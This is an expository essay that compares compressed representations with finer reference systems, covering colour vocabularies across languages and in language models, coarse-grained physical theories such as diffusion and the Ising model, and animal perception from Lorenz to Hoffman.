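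To illustrate the terms, suppose there are four equally common colours. Colours 1 and 2 look alike, and so do 3 and 4. A speaker who sees one of the colours gives it a probability of ¾ and its lookalike a probability of ¼.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, {1,2} and {3,4} | 1 | 1 |
| Two words, {1,3} and {2,4} | 1 | 0.19 |
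| Four words | 2 | 1.19 |
| Four words, but speakers use the lookalike's word one time in five | 1.28 | 1.07 |

Both two-word vocabularies have the same complexity, but the one that groups similar colours is about five times as accurate. Going from two words to four adds one bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of accuracy. If speakers always use the same word for a given colour, four words are therefore worthwhile only when β is above 5.3. If β is below 1, a single word is best, because a word can't carry more information about the colour than about the speaker's impression of it.

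The last row of the table shows, more surprisingly, that inconsistent naming can be efficient. When β is 5, the vocabulary whose speakers waver has the lowest, and therefore best, F at −4.05, compared with −4 for the better two-word vocabulary and −3.94 for the consistent four-word one. Zaslavsky and colleagues found the same in their full model, where the best vocabularies have soft boundaries and sometimes leave whole regions of colour without an agreed name, as real languages do.

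### How close real languages come

For each value of β, a computer can search for the vocabulary with the lowest F. Together these vocabularies trace a curve that gives the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. Zaslavsky and colleagues plotted the 110 languages and American English against this curve and found all of them close to it. They scored each language by how far its F lay above the minimum, divided by β, using whichever β suited that language best. The average inefficiency was 0.18 bits and the average β was 1.03. (Both averages leave out 15 languages with too few responses for some chips.)

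Zaslavsky and colleagues used several baselines to judge whether 0.18 bits is small. The first was an earlier theory by Regier, Kemp and Kay, which measures complexity by counting a language's main colour words. Languages fell short of that theory's optimum by an average of 0.70 bits. Zaslavsky and colleagues also compared each language's naming pattern with the one each theory predicted, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. The information bottleneck scored 0.18 and the older theory 0.47. When they kept only the most popular name for each chip, the two theories did about equally well, at 0.31 and 0.32. The newer theory therefore matches the data better because it predicts where speakers disagree.

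For the next baseline, Zaslavsky and colleagues shifted each language's naming pattern around the circle of hues by one column of chips, then two, and so on, producing 39 variants of each language. A variant has the same number of words as the real language and much the same pattern of agreement, but its boundaries fall in different places. Of the real languages, 93% were more efficient than all their variants, and the rest were more efficient than most of theirs. This is good evidence that the position of the boundaries matters.

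They also generated 1,800 artificial vocabularies of 3 to 20 words by scattering random blobs over colour space. These had an average inefficiency of 0.33 bits, so a vocabulary can get fairly close to the limit just by grouping similar colours. The average inefficiency of real languages is a little more than half that. American English, at 0.42 bits, was less efficient than the average artificial vocabulary. One likely reason is that the study's estimate of how often people need each colour came almost entirely from languages with fewer colour words than English.

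A language can be near the limit and still lose a lot of information. Ejagam, spoken in Nigeria and Cameroon, has three main colour words and an inefficiency of only 0.06 bits. Its speakers convey less about a colour chip with one word than English speakers do, but about as much as a vocabulary that simple allows.

The curve also suggests how vocabularies might grow. As β rises, the best vocabulary gains new categories at successive thresholds, in roughly the order that Berlin and Kay proposed. The main exception is yellow, which comes first on the curve, whereas real languages with few colour words have categories for black, white and red but no dominant yellow category. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be reasonably efficient but not optimal.

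### Equal bits, different losses

Accuracy adds up all the distinctions that a listener can recover, so two vocabularies can have the same score but preserve different distinctions. Suppose now that everyone can tell the four colours apart perfectly. Identifying one of them takes two bits. A vocabulary with the words {1,2} and {3,4} keeps one bit and loses one, and so does one with the words {1,3} and {2,4}.

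Suppose these are the colours of berries. Berries of colours 1 and 2 are ripe, and those of colours 3 and 4 are unripe. Colours 1 and 3 belong to an edible species, and 2 and 4 to a poisonous one. Someone who hears a word from the first vocabulary always knows whether the berry is ripe but can only guess whether it is poisonous. With the second vocabulary, it is the other way round.

Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, trace the Blackwell order to a theorem that the American statistician David Blackwell proved in 1953. One representation serves every decision at least as well as another exactly when someone who has only the first could produce the second from it, by merging its states, adding random noise or both. In symbols, if A and B are the two representations and x is the true state, there must be fixed probabilities λ(b|a) such that

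P(b|x) = Σ P(a|x) λ(b|a)

where the sum runs over the states a of A. Information theorists call B a *garbling* of A.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove because anyone who has A can turn it into B, which is also why the weather bulletin ranks above the newspaper. The other half, which Rauh and colleagues call much more difficult to prove, is that if A cannot be garbled into B, then B is strictly better for some decision.

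Neither berry vocabulary is a garbling of the other. The first uses the same word for colours 1 and 2, so any rule for replacing that word must treat the two colours alike, but the second vocabulary has different words for them. Similarly, the second uses the same word for colours 1 and 3, which the first distinguishes. So neither vocabulary is better for every purpose.

A vocabulary that keeps more bits isn't always more useful either. A vocabulary with three words, {1}, {2} and {3,4}, keeps 1.5 bits. It is at least as good as {1,2} and {3,4} for every purpose, because merging its first two words gives that vocabulary. But someone who uses it to avoid poison will be right only 75% of the time, while someone with the one-bit vocabulary {1,3} and {2,4} will always be right. The number of bits therefore doesn't show which distinctions were lost. A garbling of a representation can't contain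 more information than the original, but *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) points out that Blackwell's theorem goes further than this rule, because it gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

The information bottleneck avoids part of this problem by assuming in advance which distinctions matter. In the earlier table, blurred perception made {1,2} and {3,4} far more accurate than {1,3} and {2,4}, because listeners got credit for coming close to the right colour. That standard is sensible for describing how a thing looks, but wrong for a forager whose edible and poisonous berries look nearly the same. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* instead judges colour words by how well they help someone identify an object in a photograph from among 91 types, such as apples and bananas. The method had some success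 in finding distinct colour classes.

### Other colour spaces and other frequencies

The colour study depends on several choices, and Zaslavsky and colleagues tested many of them. They replaced CIELAB with another standard colour space, CIELUV. They made the speaker's perception sharper and then blurrier. They also replaced their estimate of how often people need to mention each colour, first with equal frequencies for all colours, then with how often each colour appears on foreground objects in photographs.

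| Change to the study | Inefficiency (bits) | Mismatch with the predicted naming pattern | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.03 |
| CIELUV instead of CIELAB | 0.14 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| Sharper perception | 0.13 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Much blurrier perception | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.77 |
| All colours equally common | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.06 |
| Frequencies from photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.05 |

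The languages stay fairly close to the limit throughout. Predictions about which categories a language will have are less robust, because their mismatch with the actual categories more than doubles when the frequencies change.

The value of β is also hard to interpret. Zaslavsky and colleagues take 1.03 to mean that, for colour words, accuracy is only slightly more important than simplicity. But β rises to 1.77 with the blurrier perception used in earlier studies. The four-colour example suggests why. Its first two words become worthwhile as soon as β exceeds 1, because no speaker confuses a colour in one pair with a colour in the other. If perception is sharp compared with the size of the categories, most of the broad categories will probably appear when β is barely above 1. The value of β may therefore depend as much on the assumed blur as on the languages.

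Switching from CIELAB to CIELUV is a weaker test than it looks, because the two spaces share a measure of lightness and the International Commission on Illumination recommended both in 1976. Even so, a red category appears much earlier on the CIELUV curve, so the predicted order of colour words depends partly on the choice of space. The canonical system may also not be independent of the object system, because the words people know can affect how similar two colours seem to them. Zaslavsky and colleagues accept this but doubt that it biases the results much, given that one colour space accounts for such varied languages.

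The estimate of need looks more suspicious, because it came from the same vocabularies it was used to judge. Nobody recorded how often speakers of these languages talk about each colour, so Zaslavsky and colleagues found the frequencies at which each language's words would convey the most information about the chips, then averaged the results across languages. To guard against circularity, they repeatedly estimated the frequencies from four fifths of the languages and tested the theory on the remaining fifth. When they assumed equal frequencies instead, 98% of languages beat all their shifted variants. So the finding of efficiency doesn't seem to come from circular reasoning, though the close match between real and predicted categories depends heavily on the inferred frequencies.

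Some findings do disappear when the frequencies change. Edward Gibson and colleagues reported in 2017 that languages convey warm colours more precisely than cool ones, and argued that this was because people talk more about warm-coloured things. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, reproduced the pattern, then built artificial vocabularies by grouping chips purely by their distance in CIELAB. Those vocabularies also favoured warm colours, although communicative need had played no part in building them. When the researchers judged the real languages using frequencies inferred from those languages, the advantage of warm colours vanished. They still concluded that need shapes colour words, because frequencies inferred from the artificial vocabularies fitted the real languages poorly. The correlation between how rarely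 a colour comes up and how imprecisely words convey it was 0.32 with those frequencies, compared with 0.83 with the frequencies from photographs.

These checks cannot make up for the colours missing from the chips. Every chip is either grey or as saturated as possible, so the results would not reflect a language's separate words for bright and dull shades of the same hue. The study also assumes an ideal listener. Brown and Lindsey (2023) tested real listeners in *The color communication game*. In 70 pairs of English speakers and 63 pairs of Somali speakers, one person named 30 colour samples and the other picked the sample they thought their partner meant. Researchers can compare the samples with the choices to measure what listeners recover, without assuming how they interpret the words.

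It is also unclear why languages are efficient. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, describe two broad explanations for what word meanings have in common across languages. Such meanings may be easier to learn, or they may make communication more efficient. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) combines the two. Human biology may not be essential, because Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game and found much the same balance of accuracy and complexity as in human languages. The result depended on making the networks communicate in discrete symbols, which suggests that having to use words is a large part of the reason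 for the efficiency.

### Categories in language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, applied the same measure to 39 language models, using the original colour space and curve. They gave each model the 330 chips, as numerical coordinates or, for models that accept pictures, as coloured squares, and asked it to choose among English colour words. Many models drew fewer distinctions than English speakers do, despite training on enormous amounts of English. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to the human pattern. Larger models and those with extra training to follow instructions generally did better. A few models produced categories that resembled those of some little-documented languages in the World Color Survey more than those of English.

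A model might match English just by repeating its training data, so Imel and Zaslavsky ran a second experiment with invented words. They started with a random assignment of words to colours, showed a model a sample of it and had the model name all 330 chips. A sample of those answers became the examples for the next round, and so on. In an earlier experiment of this kind, Xu and colleagues had passed random colour vocabularies along 20 chains of people, and the vocabularies gradually became more like real ones. The models' vocabularies also became more efficient and more human-like. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of complexity found among people, while the other models settled on very simple vocabularies.

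Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient compression. The invented words make simple copying less likely. But the random blobs in the original study were already fairly efficient, so a model that merely tended to give the same word to similar coordinates would improve on a random starting point. The range that Gemini 2.0 achieved is harder to explain this way. The models in the study are also well behind current ones, so their failures may be weak evidence of what newer models can do.

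*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that take images as input and found that they name typical examples of colours much as people do, but differ from people on a wider range of shades. The models commonly used 21 colour terms, compared with the 11 basic ones in human studies. They also gave the same colour different names on different objects. This is not clearly a mistake, since people call hair red and wine white when they wouldn't use those words for paint of the same colour.

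Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, moved from colours to everyday categories such as furniture, fruit and birds. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, in which people had also rated how typical each item was. For more than 40 language models, they took each item's *embedding*, the list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word, and grouped the items using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The clusters matched the human categories much better than chance, averaging about 0.55 at each model's best layer on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The embeddings were much worse at reflecting typicality, such as people's view that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. For most text-generating models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.15.

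Shani and colleagues then scored the human categories and the models' clusters with a formula in the style of rate-distortion theory:

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its category)

Here X is the item, C is its category, β is 1, and the distances are between embeddings. The models' clusters had lower, and so better, scores than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues infer that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning and allow more flexible thought.

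The scores don't support that inference very well. The formula measures distortion in the model's own embedding space, which makes the model's embeddings the canonical system and human categories the object system. K-means also looks for clusters with the smallest average squared distance to their centres, which is the quantity the formula penalizes. The human categories came from people who had never seen the embeddings, so those categories were almost bound to score worse. The formula also adds bits to squared distances. Doubling every number in the embeddings would quadruple the distortion and leave the complexity unchanged, so setting β to 1 has no fixed meaning unless something else fixes the scale.

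*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about human categories. It applies the communication model from the colour study to words for household objects and animals and finds the categories efficient. The two studies' calculations can both be correct, because they measure loss against different canonical systems. The weak correlations with typicality are better evidence of a real difference between people and models, since they use what people said as the standard. To test whether human categories really are less efficient, researchers could score both sets of categories in a space built from people's judgements of how similar the items are, though that would favour the human categories instead.

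## Physical theories that leave out detail

Thermodynamics describes a gas by quantities such as temperature, pressure and volume, and leaves out the position and speed of each molecule. In such comparisons, the object system is a large-scale theory and the canonical system is the small-scale theory beneath it. The translation map is a coarse-graining, which assigns each detailed state to one large-scale state. Unlike a colour word, which only has to describe a colour, a physical theory also has to predict what happens next, so it matters whether the missing detail would have improved the predictions.

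### What a count of heads preserves

Suppose someone tosses four fair coins and reports only the number of heads. The full result is one of 16 equally likely sequences, so its entropy is 4 bits. The number of heads can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, so its entropy is about 2.03 bits. The report therefore loses about 1.97 bits of information about which coins landed heads.

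Now suppose that the coins may be biased, and that all four share the same unknown probability p of landing heads. A sequence with k heads has probability pᵏ(1 − p)⁴⁻ᵏ, so the six sequences with two heads are equally likely whatever p is. Someone who knows that there were two heads learns nothing more about p by seeing which coins they were. Statisticians call the count a *sufficient statistic* for p. In general, a summary T of some data X is sufficient for a parameter θ if

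P(X | T, θ) is the same for every θ

In that case T has as much mutual information with θ as X does. The report loses nearly half the bits in the tosses but none of the information about the bias.

Ignoring the order of the tosses assumes that the coins share a bias and land independently. If each coin tended to land the same way as the one before, the order would matter, because two heads followed by two tails would be better evidence of that tendency than alternating heads and tails. A summary is sufficient only for a particular parameter in a particular model, so someone with the wrong model may discard information they need.

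### When a coarse description predicts its own future

If someone picks one of the four coins at random every minute and turns it over, a count of k heads falls by one with probability k/4 and otherwise rises by one. These probabilities don't depend on which coins show heads, so a person who knows only the count can predict the next count as well as someone who sees every coin. But if the leftmost coin is always the one turned over, the count is no longer enough. Two heads become one if the leftmost coin shows heads, and three if it shows tails.

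There are two ways to get a coarse description of the future. One is to let the detailed system evolve and then coarse-grain the result. The other is to coarse-grain first and then apply a rule that uses only the coarse description. If C is the coarse-graining, T the detailed dynamics and T′ the coarse rule, the two agree when

C(T(x)) = T′(C(x)) for every detailed state x

Where chance is involved, each side gives a set of probabilities. Mathematicians say that coarse-graining *commutes* with the dynamics. (Causal abstraction, a method for finding algorithms inside neural networks, uses a related condition.)

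The AI researcher Erik Jenner applies this test to possible summaries of an urn in *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*. Someone draws red, green and blue balls without putting them back. The number of blue balls drawn passes the test, and so does the total number of red and blue balls drawn. The product of the red and blue counts fails. Suppose the urn began with five balls of each colour, and after six draws the product is 4. If the draws were four blue, one red and one green, the next product will be 8 with probability 4/9, 5 with probability 1/9, and otherwise still 4. If they were two of each colour, the next product will be 6 with probability 2/3 and can't be 5 or 8. Someone who wants to predict the product therefore has to track something else as well.

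A description can pass the test without being useful. Jenner points out that an empty model perfectly predicts everything it tracks, because it tracks nothing. Jenner therefore requires the description to also contain whatever its user cares about, such as whether a robot has caught a ball.

In physics, whether the two routes agree can also depend on how the system starts. The philosopher Katie Robertson discusses a famous case where they disagree, the spin echo, in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* (2018). Atomic spins that begin in step in a magnetic field gradually drift out of step. A coarse description then represents them as disordered and omits the correlations between them. But a radio pulse can bring the spins back into step, and they emit an echo that nobody could have predicted without those correlations.

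### Measuring what fades

The count of heads merges states. A large-scale theory can also merge small-scale parameters, so that its predictions depend on only a few combinations of them. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls the first state-space compression and the second parameter-space compression.

*Fisher information* measures the second kind. It tells an investigator how precisely some data could pin down a model's parameters. For a model that gives data x the probability P(x|θ), with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on, it is a table of numbers:

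g_μν = −Σ P(x|θ) ∂² ln P(x|θ) / ∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν

If the parameters change by small amounts δθ, the squared distance between the old and new models is Σ g_μν δθ_μ δθ_ν. Models much less than one unit apart are hard to distinguish using a single set of data. For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated with natural logarithms, is half this squared distance.

Suppose each of the four coins has its own bias, and all the biases happen to be ½. With the full sequence, the table has a 4 for each coin and 0 everywhere else. With only the count, every entry is 1. The table's *eigenvalues* give the information about each independent combination of parameters. They are 4, 4, 4 and 4 for the full sequence, and 4, 0, 0 and 0 for the count. The count's nonzero eigenvalue corresponds to an equal change in all four biases, and the zeros show that the count has no information about differences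 between the coins.

In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two standard models from physics. The first describes diffusion, the process by which a drop of ink spreads through water. Particles sit on a line of sites, and at each time step each particle stays put or hops up to three sites left or right. Seven parameters give the probabilities of the seven possible moves, and the calculation set each to 1/7. All the particles start at the same site, and an observer later measures how many are at each site, with some error.

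After one tick, the number of particles at each site directly reveals one parameter, and all seven eigenvalues are equal. After many ticks the particles have spread into a bell curve, and the eigenvalues have moved far apart. Machta and colleagues derived how each one changes with the time t when there is no overall drift:

| What the combination of parameters controls | Fisher information grows or shrinks as | Effect of waiting 100 times as long |
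|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | t^(3/2) | 1,000 times more |
| Drift to the left or right | t^(1/2) | 10 times more |
| Rate of spreading (the diffusion constant) | t^(−1/2) | 10 times less |
| Lopsidedness of the curve | t^(−3/2) | 1,000 times less |
| Weight of the curve's tails | t^(−5/2) | 100,000 times less |

The first three rows are the three terms of the ordinary diffusion equation, which explains why that equation works for so many substances. Nobody can work out the angle between the bonds in a water molecule by watching ink spread, or needs it to predict the spreading. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, illustrate this with two kinds of particle on a plane, one hopping within a square and the other within a triangle. If the two have the same diffusion constant and no drift, their distributions of positions are easy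 to tell apart after one hop but nearly the same after several.

The second model is the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each point on a square grid has a spin that points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. Machta and colleagues simulated a grid of 64 by 64 spins at its critical temperature, where aligned patches of all sizes appear. The model's 13 parameters were a magnetic field and 12 couplings between nearby spins. They coarsened the view by hiding half the spins in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the remainder, and so on. At each stage they calculated how much information the visible spins carried about the original parameters.

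Two combinations, the magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature, remained almost as easy to measure as before. The field sets the balance between up and down spins, the distance sets the typical size of the aligned patches, and a sparse sample of spins is enough to show both. Information about the other combinations faded at three different rates. In the slowest-fading group it halves at each step, in proportion to the number of visible spins. For the other two groups, the exponents given by Machta and colleagues imply that it falls by factors of 8 and 32 at each step, while those in Quinn and colleagues' later review of the same results imply factors of 4 and 8. The discrepancy does not affect the main result, because even the smaller factors would leave less than one part in 4,000 of the information about either group after six steps, when 64 of the 4,096 spins are still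 visible.

Most of this evidence was numerical. Raju, Machta and Sethna (2017), in *Information loss under coarse-graining*, derived the pattern mathematically. For diffusion, they imagined a record of one particle's position after every hop, from which someone keeps only every nth entry. Near a bell curve, the Fisher information about the μth feature of the hops changes by a factor of

n^(1−μ)

where the first feature is the average hop, the second is the spread and the third is the lopsidedness. With every tenth entry, the observer keeps all the information about drift, a tenth of the information about spread and a hundredth of the information about lopsidedness. Drift survives because the best estimate of it uses only the first and last positions, which are still in the record. In other words, the total distance travelled is a sufficient statistic for the drift.

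In the hopping model, by contrast, information about drift increases with time because an observer who waits longer gets new data. This is compatible with the result for the thinned record, which keeps only part of the original data and so cannot contain more Fisher information than the full record.

Raju and colleagues extended the argument to magnets and similar systems near a critical point, using the *renormalization group*, a method of repeatedly coarse-graining a model and rescaling what is left. Physicists call a parameter relevant if its influence grows under this procedure and irrelevant if it shrinks. Raju and colleagues found that coarse-graining preserves information about relevant parameters and destroys information about irrelevant ones. The derivation covers only classical systems and assumes that parameters change linearly from one scale to the next. For magnets, the researchers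 say their confidence comes from the earlier simulations.

### Are some simplifications natural?

Competent observers may not all arrive at temperature and drift, because how much a parameter matters depends on when and how they measure the system. In the hopping model, no parameter was more important than any other after one tick, and differences appeared only when the observer waited. Machta and colleagues add that experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time should show no such hierarchy.

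Transtrum, Hart and Qiu make a more general version of this point in *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014). They argue that there is no natural measure of distance between two settings of a model's parameters until someone specifies the observations. It follows that no parameter is important or unimportant in itself. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) treats coarse-graining as lossy compression, so the best simplification depends on which errors matter and how large an error is tolerable, the same kind of choice that affected the scores for flat maps.

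This view sounds absurd if it means that large-scale physics depends on what people happen to know. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, object that an ice cube would then melt when someone became sufficiently ignorant of it. The physicist Carlo Rovelli avoids this objection with the version in *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021), where a system's large-scale variables are the few through which a second system interacts with it. Nobody chooses these variables, because the interactions are physical facts, but the variables would be different if the second system interacted differently. Rovelli compares this to the rotation of the night sky, which is real but appears only to those on a spinning planet. In *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (2015), he conjectures that even the growth of entropy is relative in this way, though the idea remains speculative.

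Philosophers have recently defended similar positions. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, examine the classic arguments that thermodynamics is centred on human beings and conclude that these arguments instead make it relative to an agent's resources. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, argue that the division between objective and subjective is too crude for thermodynamics. The spin echo fits these views well, because the correlations between the spins make a great practical difference, but only to someone with a radio transmitter.

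The opposing case starts from the fact that few simplifications work. The 16 outcomes of four coins can be grouped in more than 10 billion ways, and hardly any of these would interest anyone. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) therefore distinguishes all mathematically possible groupings from the much smaller set that a physical description allows.

Robertson argues that the limits of measuring instruments don't explain which groupings physicists use. Derivations of the standard equations don't depend on an instrument's resolution, and better microscopes seem unlikely to change the equations. A measurable quantity can also be useless for prediction. Someone could calculate the centre of mass of Cambridge's population, but if predicting its movement required following every resident, it would be a poor basis for a theory. For Robertson, the right coarse-graining is one whose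 variables evolve independently of the discarded details, and the dynamics determine whether they do. On this account, the spin echo is a case where the variables still depend on those details. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) takes a similar view, adding that there is often a more or less unique coarse-graining of this kind, and that without such independence entropy can fall as well as rise.

John Wentworth makes a different argument in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, using a gas whose molecules behave like billiard balls. Each collision magnifies small differences, so predicting further ahead requires knowing the starting positions to more decimal places. Every observer has finite precision, so they eventually lose track of everything except conserved quantities such as energy. Wentworth argues that even a superintelligence would track the energy and treat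 the rest as random.

Wentworth supports this with a calculation about functions that turn a million bits into one. For a function picked at random, knowing all but 50 of the input bits gives, on average, less than a thousandth of a trillionth of a bit of information about the output. Nearly all functions are this sensitive to missing input bits, so the few that are not stand out as worth tracking.

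One commenter's counterexample shows that a conserved quantity is not always a natural simplification. Suppose, to put it in terms of coins, that someone always turns over an even number of them. Whether the number of heads is odd or even then never changes, so anyone who knows it now can predict it perfectly. But if the coins are fair and one is hidden, an observer who sees all the others still has no idea whether the total is odd or even. The energy of a gas is much easier to estimate from a sample of its molecules. A natural simplification therefore has to remain valid as the system changes and also be possible to estimate from incomplete data. The second requirement depends on observers, but much more weakly than one based on a particular instrument's resolution, because it applies to nearly all observers.

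A harder problem for this side is that several descriptions of the same system can pass the test, and the empty model always does. A fluid may have one good theory in terms of local densities and another in terms of overall averages. Robertson accepts that which description is useful may depend on human interests, and that creatures small enough to manipulate single molecules might not regard the second law of thermodynamics as an obvious regularity. But Robertson thinks this dependence on interests is found throughout science and gives no special reason to distrust coarse-graining.

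Shalizi and Moore combine the two answers, and their account seems the most convincing. They start with whatever an observer can measure and wants to predict, which is a subjective choice. If those quantities don't predict their own future, the observer adds distinctions until they do, and the system's dynamics determine which distinctions are needed. For example, the present magnetic field doesn't determine how a piece of iron will respond, because the response also depends on past fields. Adding the iron's current magnetization makes that history unnecessary. Formally, two histories of observations belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future observations, so the state is a sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future. Shalizi and Moore prove that there is a unique coarsest set of such states for any starting choice.

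Shalizi and Moore also calculate how much of a description is useful for prediction. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the fluctuating internal energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of these, or 87%, help to predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the exact state of all the molecules takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of these help to predict the exact state even a nanosecond later. A larger share of the coarse description is therefore useful for predicting its later values, although it contains almost none of the detail. This advantage depends on the interval between measurements. Shalizi and Moore point out that if someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas only once a year, one year's reading does not help to predict the next.

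## Animal perception judged by human science

An animal's senses give it a compressed picture of its surroundings. Biologists judge that picture by taking the animal's perception as the object system and present-day physics and biology as the canonical one. The translation map is harder to settle for an animal than for a flat map or a gas, because the animal can't explain what its perceptions stand for.

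Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* discusses the well-known case of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, whose males try to mate with a kind of brown beer bottle because its colour and shine resemble those of a female's wing cases. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman treats this as evidence that the beetles don't perceive the world accurately. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen replied that a beetle may be correctly perceiving a shiny brown surface. The beetle's perception is wrong if it stands for "female", but if it stands for "shiny and brown", it only leaves out the difference between a beetle and a bottle.

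### The water shrew and the short cut

In *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz used comparisons between animals to revise Immanuel Kant's theory of knowledge. Kant held that the mind imposes space, time and causality on experience in advance, and that nobody can know what things are like apart from these forms of thought. Lorenz agreed that people are born with these forms but argued that they had evolved, as organs do. A horse's hoof suits the steppe before the foal is born, and Lorenz thought the human sense of space suits the world for the same reason.

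Lorenz's main example was the water shrew. In unfamiliar surroundings a water shrew creeps about, sniffing and feeling with its whiskers, until it has learned a route by heart. It learns short runs of movement that gradually lengthen and join up. After that it runs the route at speed and uses its senses mainly to check that it is still on course. If someone removes an obstacle it usually jumps, the shrew loses its place, runs back to an earlier stretch and tries again, like a child interrupted while reciting a poem. It can't run the route backwards without learning it afresh. Where two loops of the route almost touch, the shrew still goes the long way round, whereas a rat soon takes the short cut.

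Lorenz judged the shrew from what he called the "observation tower" of human perception. A person watching can confirm that the shrew has the places in the right order, but it lacks the distances between them, so its picture is incomplete but not wrong. The picture may even contain the distances in a form the shrew can't use. A surveyor who knew the length and direction of every movement in the routine could plot the route and see that the loops nearly meet, just as someone with the right formula can get true distances from a Mercator map.

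Lorenz made a similar comparison between animal and human understanding of causes. An animal that salivates when its keeper appears has learned that one event regularly comes before another. Human beings add that a cause passes energy to its effect, so they can deny that lightning causes thunder even though the flash always comes first. Here too, Lorenz thought the animal's version was correct as far as it went.

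Behaviour can mislead an observer about what an animal knows. One of Lorenz's greylag geese slept upstairs in his room. As a gosling it had run past the stairs to a window before turning back to climb them, and it kept making this detour, which slowly shrank. One evening Lorenz let it in late and it hurried straight up. After three steps it stopped, gave a warning cry, went back down, made the detour and then climbed calmly. Anyone who had seen only its usual route would have thought that, like the shrew, it could not recognise a short cut.

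### From the shrew to human beings

Lorenz compared an animal's picture of the world to cross-stitch embroidery. A cross-stitch flower is made of squares, although the real flower has none. If one square juts out from a straight edge, something on the flower juts out there, but only embroidery on a finer canvas could show whether it fills the whole square. People can check the shrew's picture against their own finer one. Nobody has a finer picture than the human one, so Lorenz inferred that people are surely blind to many things too, and can no more name them than the shrew can name the short cuts it has missed.

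This argument from analogy doesn't show how much people miss. Lorenz had some independent evidence, though. In atomic physics, everyday ideas of space, substance and cause stop fitting the experimental results, as one would expect if they evolved for handling larger things. But physicists discovered that failure with instruments and mathematics, so the limits of human perception are not necessarily the limits of human science. Lorenz agreed that science gradually sheds what is peculiar to human beings. A rational being without eyes, for example, could understand the wave theory of light.

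Comparing species also made Lorenz more confident that a real world lies behind their pictures of it. Species with very different senses cope with the same regularities, and Lorenz likened them to independent witnesses whose accounts broadly agree.

The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, who edited the English translation of Lorenz's essay, developed the approach further. He coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*. He repeatedly declined to be called the field's founder, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*. In the 1974 essay, Campbell described vision as a substitute for finding obstacles by bumping into them. It works because most things that block light also block a moving body. The exceptions are glass, which stops a body but not light, and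 fog, which does the reverse. Only someone who can check vision against touch or physics would discover that eyes detect solid objects indirectly. Like Lorenz, Campbell concluded that human knowledge of the world is indirect and fallible, though good enough to have kept our ancestors alive.

### When too much is as bad as too little

Lorenz and Campbell both expected natural selection to favour roughly accurate perceptions. Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash, with several colleagues, argue that it usually doesn't. They reason that an animal's survival depends on the *payoff* of what it finds, meaning how much the find helps it survive and reproduce, and that payoff need not rise and fall with any physical quantity.

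Suppose an animal drinks from pools that hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 units of water, all equally common. Small pools are foul and large ones hide crocodiles, so the payoffs are 0, 2, 6, 6, 2 and 0. The animal comes across two pools at random and chooses one. How well it does depends on which pools it can tell apart:

| Pools that give the same sensation | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| All of them | 2.67 |
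| {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | 3.22 |
| {3, 4} and {1, 2, 5, 6} | 3.78 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} | 3.78 |
| None: every amount feels different | 4.00 |

The second row shows the best an animal with two sensations can do if one of them always means more water than the other. The animal in the third row does better, although it can't tell which of two pools holds more. Both sets of sensations carry 0.92 bits about the amount of water, so the difference comes entirely from which distinctions they keep.

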